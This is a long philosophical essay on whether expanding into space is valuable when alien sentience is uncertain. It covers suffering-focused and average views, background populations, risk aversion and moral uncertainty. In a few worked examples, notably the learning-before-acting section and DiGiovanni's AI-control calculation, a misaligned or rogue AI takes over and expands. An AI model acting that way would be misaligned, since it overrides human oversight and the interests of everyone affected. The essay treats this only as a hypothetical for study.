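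The Center on Long-Term Risk proposed a similar test for humanity's future. Under this test, reducing extinction risk is good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than the number of units of happiness you think it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. Some prominent effective altruists privately told the center that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. The center thought the ratio was probably above one but far below a million, because such a confident prediction would need an enormous amount of evidence. The test compares humanity's future with an empty universe, so anyone who expects aliens also has to subtract the value of what those aliens would do.

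DiGiovanni argued that if good lives depend on many things, suffering may outweigh the good even when it is given no extra moral weight. Many people think a valuable future needs freedom, friendship, discovery and other things together, and that a universe of mindless pleasure would fall far short. But a universe of mindless pain would still be terrible. If so, an alien civilization could fail to create much value in many ways, while one mistake would be enough to cause suffering.

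#### When no amount of happiness is enough

On some views, no finite weight is high enough, because no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. If some of the aliens would suffer that badly, a is negative however happy the others are.

DiGiovanni defends such views by pointing to a difficulty for the total view. The total view implies that a world with a vast number of people in unrelieved agony could be better than one with a huge population whose lives are free of suffering and as good as you like, as long as the first world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Counting suffering 8.4 times as much doesn't avoid this, since 8.4 times as many barely good lives would make up for it.

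Refusing to trade happiness for agony avoids that problem but creates another. Someone who refuses would prefer a mediocre world to one that is almost perfect but has a tiny risk of a single terrible experience. DiGiovanni replied that ordinary expected-value reasoning has a similar problem with tiny probabilities, because it can accept near-certain agony for a minuscule chance of something wonderful enough. Both views therefore have trouble with extreme cases, but that doesn't make it easier to believe that one person's agony could outweigh a galaxy of happy lives.

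### Why cooperate with people who want to expand

None of these authors concludes that anyone should try to cause human extinction. Tomasik expected somebody to continue developing technology and settling space whatever suffering reducers did. He thought that stopping them would take extreme measures, and that those who kept going would eventually hold most of the power. He recommended that suffering reducers compromise by letting others pursue their plans in space and asking for safeguards in return, such as not spreading wildlife or running simulations that suffer.

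For example, suppose resistance has a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering from expansion, while negotiation has a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it. Negotiation then prevents five times as much suffering on average. Tomasik added that compromise also helps if he is wrong about expansion, which he gave a 30% chance of preventing more suffering than it causes.

He compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. In computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful strategies never cheated first but responded when the other side cheated. Similarly, suffering reducers could start by cooperating and withdraw cooperation temporarily if people who want to expand ignored their concerns. In the short term, opposing groups of donors could agree to stop funding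 campaigns against each other and spend the money on a project they both support.

Most people already care about preventing suffering, but Tomasik feared that hostility toward other people's hopes would make "suffering reducer" a term of abuse. DiGiovanni likewise argued that violent or disruptive attempts to raise extinction risk would be counterproductive even for someone who thought extinction would be good. Such attempts could also cause a catastrophe that people survived, leaving them less cooperative and with worse values. He appealed to moral uncertainty and common sense as well.

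Someone can refuse to raise extinction risk without working to lower it. Tomasik stopped supporting efforts against extinction risks other than AI, and DiGiovanni recommended working directly on the quality of the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already argued against this kind of view. They said that preventing pandemics and nuclear war also prevents smaller catastrophes, after which the survivors might rush to build dangerous AI, and that it usually requires countries to cooperate more. DiGiovanni agreed that these side effects are good but thought that anyone who mainly wants cooperation should promote it directly.

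The Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that some people try to ensure that humanity has a future in space while others work on what could go wrong there. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) recommends concentrating on the worst outcomes, because some futures could be far worse than typical ones. Its examples include vengeful or malevolent people who gain control of powerful technology, and an interstellar civilization that exploits sentient minds for its computing. People who want to fill galaxies with happy lives also have strong reason to prevent those outcomes.

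In 2025, DiGiovanni went further and argued that we may have no idea whether any action makes the long-term future better or worse. This would undermine the case for much charitable work, including preventing extinction and improving what comes after it. Vinding, in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, doubts that we are so ignorant but asks what would follow if we were. In his example, a compassionate general who could stop soldiers from torturing people would do so at once, even without knowing how this would affect the distant future.

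In a companion essay, Vinding suggests giving at least some weight to a view that counts only the consequences we can reasonably foresee. If counting all consequences gives no answer, we should follow the narrower view, even if we give it only 5% of the weight. In one of his illustrations, which allows for expansion into space, almost everything that matters happens within the next 10,000 years. No ship from Earth could reach even the nearest large galaxy in that time, so the aliens it might displace there would not affect the decision.

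## Views on which distant aliens matter even if nobody displaces them

Most of the universe is beyond the reach of anything launched from Earth, and aliens who live there lose nothing when Earth's settlers take a galaxy. On the total view, these aliens don't affect the value of expansion. If their welfare adds up to 500 and Earth's settlers would add 10, the choice is between totals of 500 and 510. If the aliens feel nothing, the choice is between 0 and 10. Expansion adds 10 in both cases. Philosophers call a view *separable* if it lets us ignore everyone who is equally well off whatever we choose.

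Many views are not separable. The simplest is the average view, on which the value of an outcome is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Aliens we could never reach count towards that average, but only if they are sentient, assuming that a being without experience has no welfare.

### How distant aliens change an average

Suppose N beings exist with average welfare w, and Earth's settlers would add n more with welfare u. Total welfare rises from Nw to Nw + nu, so the average changes by

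(Nw + nu)/(N + n) − w = n(u − w)/(N + n)

The settlers raise the average only if they are better off than the beings who already exist. How much they raise it depends on how many others there are. In this example, N includes ten billion people on Earth and the rest are aliens, with w = 4 and u = 6:

| Change in average welfare | Few aliens (N = 10¹¹) | Many aliens (N = 10¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a trillion settlers | 1.82 | 0.0020 |
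| Add ten trillion settlers | 1.98 | 0.0198 |
| Give each person on Earth one extra unit of welfare | 0.10 | 0.00001 |

If there are few aliens, the first trillion settlers raise the average most of the way from 4 to 6, so later ones can add very little. If there are many aliens, ten times as many settlers do nearly ten times as much good. All the effects are smaller with many aliens, but the benefit to people on Earth shrinks most. Adding ten trillion settlers does about 20 times as much good as benefiting people on Earth if there are few aliens, and nearly 2,000 times as much if there are many.

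The aliens' happiness can also change whether adding people makes the world better or worse. If the aliens averaged 8, adding settlers with good lives at 6 would make the world worse. If they averaged −5, adding people whose lives were slightly bad would make it better.

### The Egyptology objection

The average view implies that a couple wondering whether having a child would make the world better need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace this objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit in 1984. They think it is just as implausible that the couple's decision should depend on aliens in galaxies so distant that exchanging messages with them would take longer than a human lifetime.

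Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, replies by averaging welfare only among people born at about the same time, then adding up the averages. The welfare of ancient Egyptians then no longer affects which decisions are best today, but the welfare of distant aliens born this year still does. Under the theory of relativity, observers moving at different speeds can also disagree about which distant aliens were born this year.

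Tarsney and colleagues consider another problem decisive. Suppose two people with welfare 31 and 21 are born in one period, and a third with welfare 11 in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person with welfare 21 is instead born in the later period, and all three people are worse off by 1, the averages become 30 and 15. These add up to 45, so Grill's view counts the change as an improvement.

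Another reply is to count only beings our choices could still affect, which excludes both the Egyptians and unreachable aliens. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, object that it is hard to see why improving our part of the universe should count in favor of an act that makes the universe worse overall.

They also show that two people who follow this rule can work against each other. Ann can create either one life at welfare 0, which will end before Ben chooses, or one at −1, which will begin when he chooses. Ben can create one life at 6 or three at 5. If Ann creates the life at 0, Ben ignores it and creates the life at 6, so Ann's average is 3. If she creates the life at −1, Ben counts it and creates three at 5 to raise the average, which is then 3.5. Ann therefore creates the life at −1, although both would prefer the life at 0 followed by three at 5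 to this outcome.

Avoiding the Egyptology objection completely also has drawbacks. Given some technical assumptions, it requires an additive view, on which each life adds a fixed amount of value regardless of who else exists. Tarsney and Thomas note that every such view has an unwelcome implication: either enough lives barely worth living are better than any number of excellent ones, or enough lives barely worth living are worse than any number of miserable ones.

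### When the background population is large

Tarsney and Thomas define the "background population" as the beings who will exist at the same welfare levels whatever we choose. They prove that if this population is large enough, many non-additive views rank our options the same way an additive view would.

For the average view, the formula above shows why. When N is far larger than n, dividing by N + n is nearly the same as dividing by N, whichever option we choose, so the ranking depends only on n(u − w). A critical-level view gives the same ranking, because it adds up how far each new life is above or below a fixed level, in this case the background average.

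Suppose we can create either a trillion lives at welfare 1 or ten billion at welfare 10. In an otherwise empty universe, the average view favors the ten billion. If there is also a background population of 100 billion beings with an average welfare of 0, the options tie, because both give an overall average of about 0.91. If the background population is any larger, the average view favors the trillion.

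The theorems cover several other families of views:

| How the view values a population | What its rankings approach |
|---|---|
| Average welfare, or average welfare times a size factor that levels off | A critical-level view |
| Total or average welfare, minus a penalty for inequality | An additive view, usually with extra weight for the worse off |
| Most weight for the worst-off, with weights that level off above zero | The total view |
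| Most weight for the worst-off, with weights that shrink towards zero by a constant factor | Absolute priority for the worse off |

The inequality result holds only if the measure of inequality changes smoothly with the distribution of welfare, and the resulting weights depend on the whole distribution in the background. The total-view result holds only if no new life is worse than the worst life in the background.

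The last row is the exception because its limit is not additive in the ordinary sense. Its critical level is the highest welfare in the background. If there are enough blissful aliens, adding one excellent life slightly worse than theirs can be so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas write that this "seems crazy to us".

Even without aliens, the background is large. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the last 500 million years. They then calculate how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction. In their example, survival would mean 10¹⁷ future people on Earth with twice our welfare, the background average is 0, and the risk is 50%. Reducing that risk by one in a hundred million would justify these sacrifices:

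| Background population, on the average view | Share of each living person's welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000002% |
| 10¹³ (past mammals, counted for less if they had short lives and small brains) | 0.004% |
| 10²⁰ (past vertebrates, or a thousand alien civilizations as populous as Earth's) | 20% |

A critical-level view gives 20% in every row.

A large background population can also change how much displacement matters. Suppose each unit of resources supports one life, Earth's settlers have welfare 1, and aliens everywhere have welfare 0.6. On the average view, displacing some of these aliens is no loss, because removing them leaves the average unchanged. Each unit Earth settles then adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, however many of the units others would have settled. The total view gives 0.4 per unit only if others would have settled all of them.

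People with non-additive views are also open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy accepts the total view. The Andromedans could create vast numbers of tiny animals with bland experiences and send us proof. The background average would fall to nearly zero, and we would start acting as if we accepted the total view. This works only if the animals are sentient, or at least if we believe they are.

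### If most alien civilizations feel nothing

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the universe is at least 154 times larger than the part we could reach. If spacefaring civilizations are common, nearly all of them are out of reach, and together they could far outnumber Earth's settlers. But they count as part of the background population, the beings our choices don't affect, only if they are sentient.

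It matters little if most alien civilizations feel nothing. Suppose there are a thousand, each as populous as Earth's will be. If a quarter of them are sentient, the sentient background population is still 250 times as large as Earth's, and doubling the number of settlers nearly doubles the good they do. If only one is sentient, doubling the number of settlers increases the good they do by only a third.

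If no distant aliens are sentient, and we set aside alien wildlife, the background consists of Earth's past animals. Their average welfare is probably near zero, so the critical level is too. But they are far too few for the average view to behave like an additive one. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that an interstellar civilization could support about 10⁵² lives. Spread over 20 billion galaxies, that is 5 × 10⁴¹ per galaxy, or 10²¹ times the number of vertebrates that have ever lived on Earth. Filling one galaxy would bring the average almost exactly to the settlers' level, so settling the rest would barely change it. On the average view, we would therefore still have strong reason to survive, but hardly any to settle distant galaxies.

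The doubt may also apply to all aliens at once, for example because nobody knows whether machines can feel. The convergence result covers uncertain choices only if a large background population is certain to exist. In the earlier example, the trillion settlers have welfare 6. If there are 10¹⁵ sentient aliens who average 8, the settlers lower the average by 0.002. If those aliens feel nothing, and the background is instead 10¹¹ beings who average 4, the settlers raise it by 1.82. Even if we are 99% sure that the aliens feel, the expected change is about +0.016.

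Someone who maximizes expected average welfare should therefore act almost as if the aliens feel nothing, for the same reason that Cook found they should act as if Earth is probably alone. Another way to handle risk on the average view is to divide *expected* total welfare by *expected* population. By that rule, the settlers lower the average by 0.002. Philosophers haven't agreed on which rule to use, and in this case whether expansion is good depends on the rule.

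### When extra value has diminishing returns

Some people think there is a limit to how good things can get. Without a limit, a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future across billions of galaxies, with extinction otherwise, could be better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the implications of a limit depend on whether it applies to the whole universe or only to the difference humanity makes.

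#### A limit for the whole universe

Suppose a universe with T galaxies of happy lives has value T/(T + 1), which approaches 1 as T grows. If the universe is otherwise empty, the first galaxy that Earth's settlers fill adds 0.5, and the next 99 together add only about 0.49.

If a billion galaxies of happy aliens already exist, each of Earth's galaxies adds only about 10⁻¹⁸. But a hundred of them add almost exactly a hundred times as much as one, because a very short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore conclude that such a view is linear in practice in a universe with vast numbers of aliens who matter morally. If the aliens feel nothing and have no other moral importance, the curvature matters again, and a few galaxies may provide most of the achievable value.

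#### A limit on the difference humanity makes

If the limit applies to humanity's contribution, aliens beyond our reach don't affect the calculation. Displaced aliens still count if we measure that contribution against what would have happened otherwise, but their sentience may barely change the value of expansion. Suppose Earth's settlers fill a hundred galaxies, with s = 0.8 and a = 0.6 as before. The net gain is 100 galaxies' worth of welfare if the aliens feel nothing and 52 if they are sentient. On the same curve, those gains have values of 0.990 and 0.981. Alien sentience therefore lowers the value by about 1%, compared with 48% on the total view.

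*No Easy Eutopia* argues that such views have a serious problem because they can favor an option that is worse by any ordinary standard. Suppose there is an even chance that machines can feel. If they can, distant alien machines have a total welfare of 10, and otherwise 0. A cautious plan on Earth would add 5 either way. A plan that relies on machine labor would add 16 if machines feel nothing, but subtract 4 if they suffer. The universe ends up with 5 or 15 under the cautious plan and 6 or 16 under the machine plan, at the same odds, so the machine plan is clearly better for the universe. But if humanity's positive contribution can't count for more than 5, the cautious plan scores 5, while the machine plan scores either 5 or −4, for an average of 0.5.

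It also matters whether good and bad things have separate limits. If they do, and one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the limit for good things, one equally miserable system could cancel more than half the value of 10²² happy ones. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, and there is no limit on how bad things can get, a small risk of a terrible future could make extinction look preferable. Moorhouse and MacAskill note an exception for cases where aliens would probably settle the region and do even worse.

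#### Diminishing returns to similar experiences

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill describes a view he developed with Tarsney, in which the limit applies separately to each kind of experience. The first copies of a wonderful experience add nearly their full value, but after a vast number of near-duplicates, further ones add almost nothing. A universe of varied lives is therefore better than one filled with copies of the best life.

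This also partly answers the Egyptology objection. Distant aliens affect the value of our lives only if they have similar experiences in enormous numbers. MacAskill finds that natural, since if trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, creating something new might well be better than creating another replica. But this makes it harder to say how distant aliens affect the value of our lives, because we would need to know what their experiences are like as well as whether they have any. It could also make displacement worse, because if the displaced aliens would have had experiences found nowhere else, more human lives couldn't replace them.

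In the comments on MacAskill's replies to critics of *The Saturation View*, one reader objected that an infinite and varied universe presumably already contains every possible experience infinitely many times, so nothing we did could improve it. In his draft, MacAskill had suggested that we could either accept that such a universe can't get any better or use infinitely small numbers to represent the improvements. Doubt about alien sentience doesn't remove the problem unless sentience is confined to a finite number of civilizations, because one in a trillion of infinitely many civilizations is still infinitely many.

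## Choosing while alien sentience is unknown

Suppose one adviser is certain that sentient beings would use a quarter of the galaxies aliens settle. Another thinks there is a 25% chance that all alien settlers are sentient and a 75% chance that none are. With e = 1, s = 0.8 and a = 0.6, as before, both advisers should value expansion from Earth at 0.88 per unit. The formula is linear in q, so someone who maximizes expected value needs only the average estimate of q.

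This shortcut fails if q rises and falls with the other quantities. For example, the self-indication assumption favors universes with more aliens and universes where a larger share of aliens are sentient. Suppose s is 1 and q is 0.4 if the assumption is right, while s is 0.6 and q is 0.1 if it is wrong. If both cases are equally likely, s still averages 0.8 and q 0.25. But s × q averages 0.23 rather than 0.20, so the expected loss from displacement is about 0.14 instead of 0.12.

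That correction is small. The difference between the two advisers matters much more if we can learn something before we choose.

### Learning before acting

Suppose that settling a region is worth 0.4, perhaps because there is a 60% chance that a misaligned AI takes over and creates nothing of value. Leaving the region to aliens is worth 1 if they are sentient and 0 if they aren't. If the second adviser is right, leaving it is worth 0.25 on average, which is less than 0.4, so we should settle if we have to choose now.

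If we could find out whether the aliens are sentient before choosing, we would leave the region to them if they are and settle it if they aren't. That has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is 0.15 more than choosing without knowing. If the first adviser is right, we have nothing left to learn unless we can tell which galaxies the sentient quarter would use.

Knowledge is worth most when the choice is close:

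| q | Best choice now | Value now | Value if we learn first | Value of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Settle | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | Settle | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | Either | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | Leave | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | Leave | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Research on alien sentience is worth nothing if it can't change the choice. When settlement is worth 1 and sentient aliens would achieve 0.6, settling is better whether or not the aliens are sentient. So the research helps with this decision only if Earth's settlers might use the region worse than sentient aliens would.

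A less reliable test raises the expected value by less. At q = 0.25, a test that is right 80% of the time raises it from 0.40 to 0.46. A test that is right 60% of the time doesn't raise it at all, because we would settle even after a positive result, which raises the probability of sentience only to one in three.

#### How much time there is to learn

Soares expected humanity to meet aliens in hundreds of millions or even billions of years, which leaves plenty of time to prepare. By Ord's figures, a million-year pause would lose only about 0.00006 of value in this example, while the knowledge would add 0.15. But as 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out, serious delays can require more agreement between countries than is feasible, because companies and governments have their own reasons to press ahead. It suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property in space and resolve disputes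 over it.

We could also keep learning after the probes leave. If we ignore the expansion of space, a radio message sent 100 million years later could still catch a probe bound for a galaxy 900 million light-years away at 90% of light speed. So the probe could leave with instructions to settle, and we could send it new ones on the way if its makers had designed it to obey them.

The makers may have to settle that last point much sooner. *Carving up the future* compares the arrival of very capable AI to Columbus's return in 1493, after which Spain and Portugal took only 15 months to divide the Americas, without maps, and suggests that comparable decisions about the long-term future could take 15 days. Some of these decisions may already be under way, because the documents that AI companies write to guide their models could fix assumptions that later systems inherit. In the constitution for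 its Claude models, for example, Anthropic asks Claude to consider the welfare of "all sentient beings". If a successor treated that phrase as a complete list of who matters, it might give no weight to aliens that plan and cooperate but feel nothing.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a few rules, such as not seizing other people's territory and not creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Legitimate authorities could update the rules later. One rule might be to leave inhabited planets alone while alien sentience remained unknown. Forethought acknowledges that the proposal would lock in a policy, and that a flaw shared by all the AIs would endanger every colony. It recommends finalizing the rules only after careful reflection, which may mean delaying the probes.

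### Two ways to be wrong

If we have to choose without knowing whether the aliens are sentient, we can make two mistakes. We can displace sentient aliens, which loses 0.6 in the example because the region would have been worth 1 rather than 0.4. Or we can yield the region to aliens that feel nothing, which loses 0.4. At q = 0.25, settling has an expected loss of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and yielding has an expected loss of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. Settling is better as long as q is below 0.4.

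Philosophers have studied similar choices about animals and AI. Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compared three principles for treating beings that might be sentient. The "incautionary" principle permits us to treat them as if they felt nothing, and the precautionary principle requires us to treat them as if they were sentient. The expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that they are sentient by the moral value they would have if they were. Sebo found the incautionary principle the least plausible. In this example, however, it permits the same choice at q = 0.25 as the expected value principle, while the precautionary principle requires giving up the region.

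*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) proposes a more flexible kind of precaution. Birch calls something a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and enough evidence to work out what might harm it and how to prevent that. Birch considers it negligent to risk making a candidate suffer without considering which precautions would be proportionate, a question he would put to panels of informed citizens. Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) adds that decision makers have often overlooked serious risks because they were too sure that something couldn't feel.

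Aliens who haven't evolved yet don't meet this definition, because nobody has any evidence about what would harm them. Birch's principles are also about causing suffering, whereas taking an empty galaxy mostly prevents lives from starting. The principles apply more naturally to a probe that finds an inhabited planet and can study the inhabitants before it builds anything.

#### Which mistake is worse

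Birch argues that wrongly denying a being's sentience is the worse mistake, because people who do so tend to cause it terrible harm, while wrongly treating something as sentient often does less serious damage that is easier to control. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that we can't decide which mistake to avoid by appealing to precaution. Someone who most wants to avoid hurting fish would restrict fishing on slight evidence that fish feel pain, while someone who most wants to protect the people who catch and eat fish would wait for stronger evidence. *Moral uncertainty and our relationships with unknown minds* argues that giving moral status to too many beings may be the greater risk.

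For aliens, the answer depends on how much settlers give up by being cautious. In a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, leaving one inhabited system alone means giving up about a hundred-billionth of the resources. Even a slight chance of killing sentient beings seems to justify that. Settlers who yield a whole region to unfeeling machines give up everything they would have created there. Birch's claim that mistaking non-sentient beings for sentient ones usually does less harm than the reverse is convincing for the single system but not for the whole region.

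#### What it means to avoid risk

In a 2026 commentary, the philosopher Żuradzki asked Birch to distinguish more clearly between forms of risk aversion, because they lead to different policies. Clatterbuck describes three of them in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*.

Some people mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes. In Clatterbuck's example, they must choose between helping 100 million farmed shrimp, which have a 10% chance of being sentient, and helping 1,000 people. The worst outcome is that the shrimp are sentient and suffer in vast numbers, so wanting to avoid it strengthens the case for helping them. One way to model this caution is to start with the value of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability.

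The same method counts against the aliens in our example. Leaving them the region guarantees a value of 0, with a 25% chance of 1. Squaring that probability makes this option worth about 0.06, compared with 0.4 for settling. We would leave the region alone only if the probability of sentience exceeded 63%, rather than 40%. The worst case for the shrimp is that they are sentient, because they would be suffering, whereas the worst case for aliens who would live happily is that they are not sentient.

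This assumes that settlement is certain to be worth 0.4. If the 0.4 instead represents a 40% chance of a value of 1 and a 60% chance of an AI takeover that leaves nothing, squaring lowers the value of settling to 0.16. The threshold for q then returns to 40%.

Other people mainly want to avoid achieving nothing or making things worse. In the example, settling improves the outcome by 0.4 with a probability of 75% and worsens it by 0.6 with a probability of 25%. If we apply the squaring to these differences, settling scores −0.6 + 0.75² × 1 ≈ −0.04, so such a person would leave the region alone. But if settlement were already planned, cancelling it would score −0.4 + 0.25² × 1 ≈ −0.34, so the same person would let it go ahead. It seems wrong for the decision to depend on which option we call doing nothing.

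The third kind of risk aversion is a dislike of acting on uncertain probabilities. Clatterbuck notes that it favors either helping beings whose sentience is more certain or doing more research. In cosmic expansion, it would favor settlement by biological humans, but not by machines whose sentience was in doubt.

### When no single estimate is justified

So far we have assumed that someone can assign a number to q. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that we can't justify precise estimates of how our actions affect the far future. There are many possible consequences that nobody has thought of, and the ones people have thought of may be a biased sample. For example, people who like taking action may more easily think of reasons it would help.

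DiGiovanni would therefore use every estimate that fits the evidence, and call one option better than another only if its expected value is higher on all of them. Otherwise the options are incomparable, and concern for everyone's welfare gives us no reason to prefer either.

In our example, settling rather than leaving is worth 0.4 − q on average. If q could reasonably be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, that value lies between −0.2 and +0.2, so we can't say whether settling is good or bad. But with e = 1, s = 0.8 and a = 0.6, expansion is worth at least 0.52 whatever q is, so it is good despite the doubt about sentience. If e might be as low as 0.4, though, expansion could be worth anything from −0.08 to 1.

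Learning first does better under this rule. If knowledge were free and perfect, it would be worth 0.4 + 0.6q, more than either settling or leaving for every q between 0 and 1. Real research is neither free nor perfect, and DiGiovanni warns that further thought may lead us only to an action that is clearly better than doing nothing, but not clearly better than what we would otherwise have done.

DiGiovanni's main example is work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. In one set of made-up numbers, the work makes expansion by a rogue AI 0.5 percentage points less likely and expansion by benevolent humans 1 point more likely. It also makes expansion by malevolent humans 0.5 points more likely and all other futures, including settlement by aliens, 1 point less likely. If these other futures have a value of 0.5, the work has a net value of 0.0005.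 But DiGiovanni allows their value to be anything from −0.2 to 1.5, and the net value of the work then ranges from 0.0075 at the low end to −0.0095, a net harm, at the high end.

The work also changes the chance that anyone from Earth expands at all, so aliens matter here even though they did not affect the earlier comparison between an aligned and a misaligned expansion.

*How does diversification follow?* replies with an example from chess. A player who has no idea what a grandmaster would do can still prefer a move because it defends the king, and that reason is incomplete but not arbitrary. This seems right about chess, where players have seen how many games end, but nobody has seen how settling a galaxy turns out. The reply therefore gives us more reason to trust familiar judgments, such as that killing peaceful strangers is wrong, than a guess about the outcome of settling a galaxy.

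### Uncertainty about how much suffering matters

Someone who is confident about the facts may still be unsure which moral view is right. One common method is to average the value of an option across moral views, giving each view a weight that reflects how plausible it seems. Take the total view and a suffering-focused view on which suffering counts five times as much as happiness, with the amounts of each from the earlier example:

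| | q = 1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Suffering counts five times as much | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Average, if both are equally plausible | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A higher probability of alien sentience, q, lowers the value of expansion on the total view and raises it by the same amount on the other view. Someone who finds the two views equally plausible could therefore ignore q when deciding whether to expand, although q matters a great deal on either view alone.

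The exact cancellation depends on how we compare the two views. In the table, a unit of happiness matters equally on both. If a unit of suffering matters equally on both instead, we have to divide the second row by five. The average then falls from 0.56 at q = 0 to 0.37 at q = 1, and the effects of q cancel only for someone who gives the suffering-focused view five-sixths of the weight. There is no obvious way to decide which scale is right.

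Averaging also fails when we include a view on which no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, because that view would dominate the average however little weight we gave it. We could avoid both problems by following the view we find most plausible, but then the importance of q would depend entirely on that view.

### Sharing and trade at a border

If humanity's descendants meet another civilization, they could take some of the available resources and leave the rest. Suppose humans can reach three units of resources and their neighbors only one. Giving away one unit would make the shares equal. If that unit is worth 1 when humans use it and 0.6 when sentient aliens do, giving it away lowers expected value by 0.4 if the aliens are certainly sentient and by 0.85 if q, the probability that they are sentient, is 0.25.

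Doubt about the aliens' sentience therefore strengthens Soares's case against such gifts. He allowed an exception if civilizations in effect have a bargain across possible worlds, in which whoever gets the larger region shares it with whoever gets the smaller. Humans would then give up stars in this world because they would have received some in another. But he guessed that such bargains have drawbacks, and that each civilization does about as well by keeping what it can reach, since luck evens out across worlds.

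Trade requires only that the aliens want things and have reason to keep their promises, so it can work even if they feel nothing. Soares tentatively expected many aliens to be grudging partners who would kill humans if humans were weaker, and a smaller number to be friendly. If aliens were about to wipe out a gentler species on a planet inside their own territory, he thought humans should trade for that species' safety rather than fight for it. For example, if the aliens expected to gain one star's worth of resources from the planet, humans could offer them two.

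Deals about experience would be harder to check. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run blissful minds on his computers if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running blissful minds may look just like one running copies of Earl, so Andy could cheat. Even if Earl found out, the news might take two million years to reach him, and he would have kept his side of the bargain until then.

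Even if humans fully inspected aliens' computers, they might not be able to tell whether the minds inside felt anything. Humans could more easily verify that aliens had kept promises to leave a planet alone or stay behind a border.

Settlers could also leave disputed space unused while they studied their neighbors. A star like the Sun uses up about 1% of its lifetime in a hundred million years, so keeping a tenth of a territory in reserve for that long would reduce the territory's value by about 0.1%. This would be worthwhile only if the settlers might give up the space, because they cared enough about fairness or thought sentient neighbors would use it better. They would also have to guard it against anyone who didn't want to wait.
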